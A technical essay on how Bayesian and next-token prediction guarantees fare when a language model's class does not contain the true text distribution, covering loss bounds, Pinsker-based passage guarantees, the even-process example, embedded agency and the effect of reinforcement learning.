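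If several members are equally close, the posterior may never settle on one. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that the posterior ends up confined to a set that may contain several hypotheses, and may never converge within it. Suppose the learner with the fair coin considers two chances of heads, 0.4 and 0.6. Each toss shifts the log odds between them by 0.41, with equal probability in either direction, so the learner swings forever between near-certainty in one and in the other.

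Averaging the two predictions at every toss would give 0.5, which is exactly right. So when the truth lies outside the class, a combination of members can be closer to it than any single member. Shalizi discusses this advantage. It may be one reason Kim's ensembles of language models had lower losses than single models, although averaging also reduces errors from a small sample.

Training a network returns one setting of the weights, whereas a Bayesian learner keeps a distribution over them. But minimizing the average log loss favors the same member of the model class as Bayesian updating does, the one with the smallest divergence from the data distribution. Results about Bayesian learners are therefore a reasonable guide to a parameter-limited network that is trained well on plenty of text.

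The model in the class with the smallest divergence from the true distribution may still be misleading in other ways. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) notes that when none of a learner's hypotheses is true, its probabilities may be poorly calibrated, and its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure may be wrong. A language model could therefore be the best next-token predictor of its size and still represent the process behind the text incorrectly.

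### Bounded total loss when the truth is in the class

A Bayesian predictor has a much stronger guarantee if its class contains the truth. Let ξ be a weighted average of all the distributions in the class, with weight w on the true distribution μ. For any text, ξ gives a probability at least w times as high as μ does, because w·μ is one of the terms in the average. The ratio μ/ξ is therefore at most 1/w, and the expected total excess loss satisfies

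E[ln(μ/ξ)] ≤ ln(1/w)

however long the text is, as Hutter shows in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*. Since the total stays finite, the excess loss per token must shrink toward zero.

Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture that includes every computable distribution. Its predictions converge to the truth for any computable source, as described in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). If each distribution has weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, the total excess loss on data from that distribution is at most K·ln 2, according to *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*.

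For example, if the shortest program for the true distribution of text had a million bits, the total excess loss of Solomonoff's mixture would be at most about 693,000 nats, however much text it predicted. A language model with a constant excess of 0.17 nats per token would exceed that total after about 4 million tokens. Solomonoff's mixture is an ideal that nobody can run, however, because it is not computable.

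The theorem tolerates a class that narrowly misses the truth. If the class contains a distribution with weight w whose total divergence from the truth never exceeds c, the bound becomes ln(1/w) + c. But this is a much stricter condition than approximate realizability at ε nats per token, which allows the total divergence to grow with the length of the text. The bound over T tokens is then

ln(1/w) + εT

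and the guaranteed average excess falls toward ε instead of zero.

Demski and Garrabrant explain that even when the truth is far from every hypothesis in its class, a Bayesian predictor's total log loss never exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by more than ln(1/w), where w is that hypothesis's weight. Solomonoff's mixture therefore does nearly as well as every computable predictor, even in an uncomputable world.

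For very large classes, a guarantee of convergence to any truth in the class does not always imply an agnostic guarantee, which is that the predictor matches the best member of the class even when the truth lies outside it. *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases* (Ryabko, 2010) compares the two guarantees for sequence prediction, measuring error by average divergence per step. Both are possible for the class of all processes with finite memory. For the class of all stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time, some predictor converges to the truth whenever the truth is in the class, but no predictor can match the best member for every truth outside it. A developer therefore cannot assume that enlarging the class preserves both guarantees.

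### From error per token to whole passages

An average divergence of ε nats per token adds up to εT over a passage of T tokens. Total variation distance translates this into behavior, since it is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, such as "the passage contains a false date." Pinsker's inequality bounds it:

total variation ≤ √(εT/2)

Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once εT reaches 2. The table gives the passage length at which the bound reaches each of three levels. The first two errors are the rounded size and data terms of Llama 3 8B.

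| Error per token | Bound reaches 0.1 | Bound reaches 0.5 | Bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 nats | under 1 token | 3 tokens | 12 tokens |
| 0.03 nats | under 1 token | 17 tokens | 67 tokens |
| 0.001 nats | 20 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |

An error of 0.17 nats therefore gives no useful guarantee about passages longer than a sentence. If Llama 3 8B's size term is approximation error, even unlimited text and perfect training would not provide such a guarantee.

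But a model may still behave well when the bound is empty, because the true distance can be far below the bound. Suppose a model is perfect except on one document in a thousand, which is in a language rare in its training data, and its excess loss there is 5 nats per token. If each document has a thousand tokens, the average divergence is 5 nats per document, well past the point where Pinsker's bound becomes empty. Yet the total variation distance is at most 0.001, because the model is exactly right about all the other documents.

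A small error at every step can also affect most passages. Suppose a model always gives probability 0.001 to a nonsense token that never occurs in real text, and is otherwise perfect. Its excess loss is 0.001 nats per token, but 63 percent of the thousand-token passages it generates contain that token. Two models with equal excess loss can therefore behave very differently, depending on where their errors fall.

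Total variation becomes uninformative for very long texts. Shalizi points out that two different ergodic processes, meaning processes whose long-run averages are the same in every run, are always at the maximum distance over infinite sequences. Someone who knew both distributions could eventually tell them apart with certainty. This is true whether the difference is a tendency to invent sources or a slight preference for "however" over "but" that no reader would mind.

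A developer with a particular purpose can score the generated text directly, for example by the fraction of programs that run. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* explains that a small Hellinger distance over whole passages would guarantee nearly the right average for any score between 0 and 1. Without that guarantee, a good result on one score is little assurance of a good result on another.

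### Whether large networks nearly contain the truth

The argument that large networks are approximately realizable starts from the size of the model class. Hutter argues that assuming a class contains the truth is not a serious constraint if the class is large enough. His main example is the class of all computable distributions, and *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* notes that valid physical theories are computable to any desired precision. Fixed-size transformers form a much smaller class, so his argument does not apply to them directly.

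The loss measurements provide more direct support. Henighan and colleagues called billion-parameter models nearly perfect for very small images. For text, if the additive law with Besiroglu's constants is right and its floor equals the entropy, some transformer the size of Llama 3.1 405B is at most 0.044 nats per token from the true distribution. The size term also shrinks steadily as models grow, and the sweeps show no sign that it levels off above zero.

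However, the sweeps do not determine the floor, so the match at that size could be close, but these measurements do not show that it is.

Models can also improve steadily with size and still have some error at every fixed size. Shalizi gives an example in which both are provable, a random sequence called the even process. It consists of ones and zeros, and every complete block of ones has even length. The probabilities for the next symbol therefore depend on whether the current block has had an even or odd number of ones so far. The hypotheses are Markov chains, which predict from only the last k symbols. If those are all ones, the block may have begun earlier, so they don't determine whether the count is even or odd.

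The smallest possible error of a chain can be calculated exactly. For even k it is

0.174/√(2^k) nats per symbol

and since a chain with memory k has 2^k adjustable probabilities, the error is a power law in the number of parameters, with exponent 0.5. A chain with k = 10 can come within 0.0055 nats of the truth, and adding two more symbols of memory halves the error. The chains of all lengths together approximate the process as closely as anyone likes, but none of them matches it. Each will sooner or later produce an odd block, which the true process never does.

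Whether a model class is approximately realizable thus depends on the tolerance. For Pinsker's bound to be informative about a thousand-token passage, the error must be below 0.002 nats per token. With the replication's constants, the size term falls below that only at about 3 quadrillion parameters, more than 7,000 times the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Extrapolating this far is unreliable, but it suggests that a class can have a small per-token error and still be too far from the true distribution for the bound to guarantee anything about whole passages.

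Demski and Garrabrant make a more general argument against realizability. They study embedded agents, which are part of the world they try to understand. Such an agent is smaller than its environment, so it cannot store an exact, detailed model of it, and the true world is not among its hypotheses. They contrast embedded agents with AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which uses Solomonoff's mixture to choose actions and is far larger than any environment it considers. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes embedding by treating the environment as a universal computer that simulates the agent.

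AIXI's class of environments is very large, but it can still exclude the true environment if that environment contains agents like AIXI. The class includes only environments that a computer can approximate in a certain sense, and AIXI itself cannot be approximated in that sense. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore outside the first one's class, and guarantees that assume the class contains the true environment do not apply.

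A similar problem arises for language models on a smaller scale. The web contains text written by larger models, and a small network probably cannot reproduce a much larger network's distribution exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* describes both modeling internet text and distilling a strong teacher into a weak student as likely cases of misspecification.

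The embedded-agency argument is strong against exact realizability but weaker against approximate realizability. A language model only has to estimate the probability of the next token given the context, which does not require a detailed model of the world. Many details of the world do not affect that probability. Others cannot be inferred from the context, so they add to the entropy and not to the model's error. The argument also does not establish how many nats per token an agent loses by being small.

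Even a small agent can sometimes have the right hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that an agent could know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the world but be unable to work out most of the consequences. A language model can be in the same position when the text follows a short rule that takes a long time to compute. Suppose a document gives two very large prime numbers and then their product. The digits of the product have zero entropy given the preceding text, but a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to calculate each one. For text like this, approximation error comes from limited computation per token, and storing more facts would not reduce it.

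### After reinforcement learning

All of these guarantees concern a model trained to predict text. Developers usually go on to train the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. A common version maximizes

average reward − b·KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the new model's distribution over answers, π₀ is the distribution before this stage, and b sets the penalty for moving away from it. Without limits on what the network can represent, the best solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(reward/b) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

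Suppose 30 percent of the answers to a question in human text are right, and the pretrained model reproduces this exactly. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and b = 0.2, the new model answers correctly 98.5 percent of the time. Its divergence from human text on this question rises from zero to 2.3 nats. By the definitions used for pretraining, this is a very large error, even though it is the change the developer wanted.

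Approximation, estimation and optimization error, measured as excess loss on text, therefore no longer describe the deployed model. A developer could define similar errors for reward, for example as the shortfall from the best behavior the architecture allows, but loss sweeps do not measure them. The pretrained model's limits still matter, because reinforcement learning has few successes to reward if the model almost never answers some kind of question correctly.

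Guarantees about prediction do not extend to actions either. Hutter's bounds cover decisions based on predictions but assume the decisions do not affect what happens next, but a deployed model's answers change what its users write back. Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing optimality results for AIXI, whose actions do affect its environment, all assume realizability, even though AIXI's bound on predictive loss does not.

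When an agent chooses actions to maximize reward, the process that generates its history can fall outside its hypothesis class. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations. Because this agent picks actions for reward instead of sampling them from its predictions, its hypotheses do not include that process.
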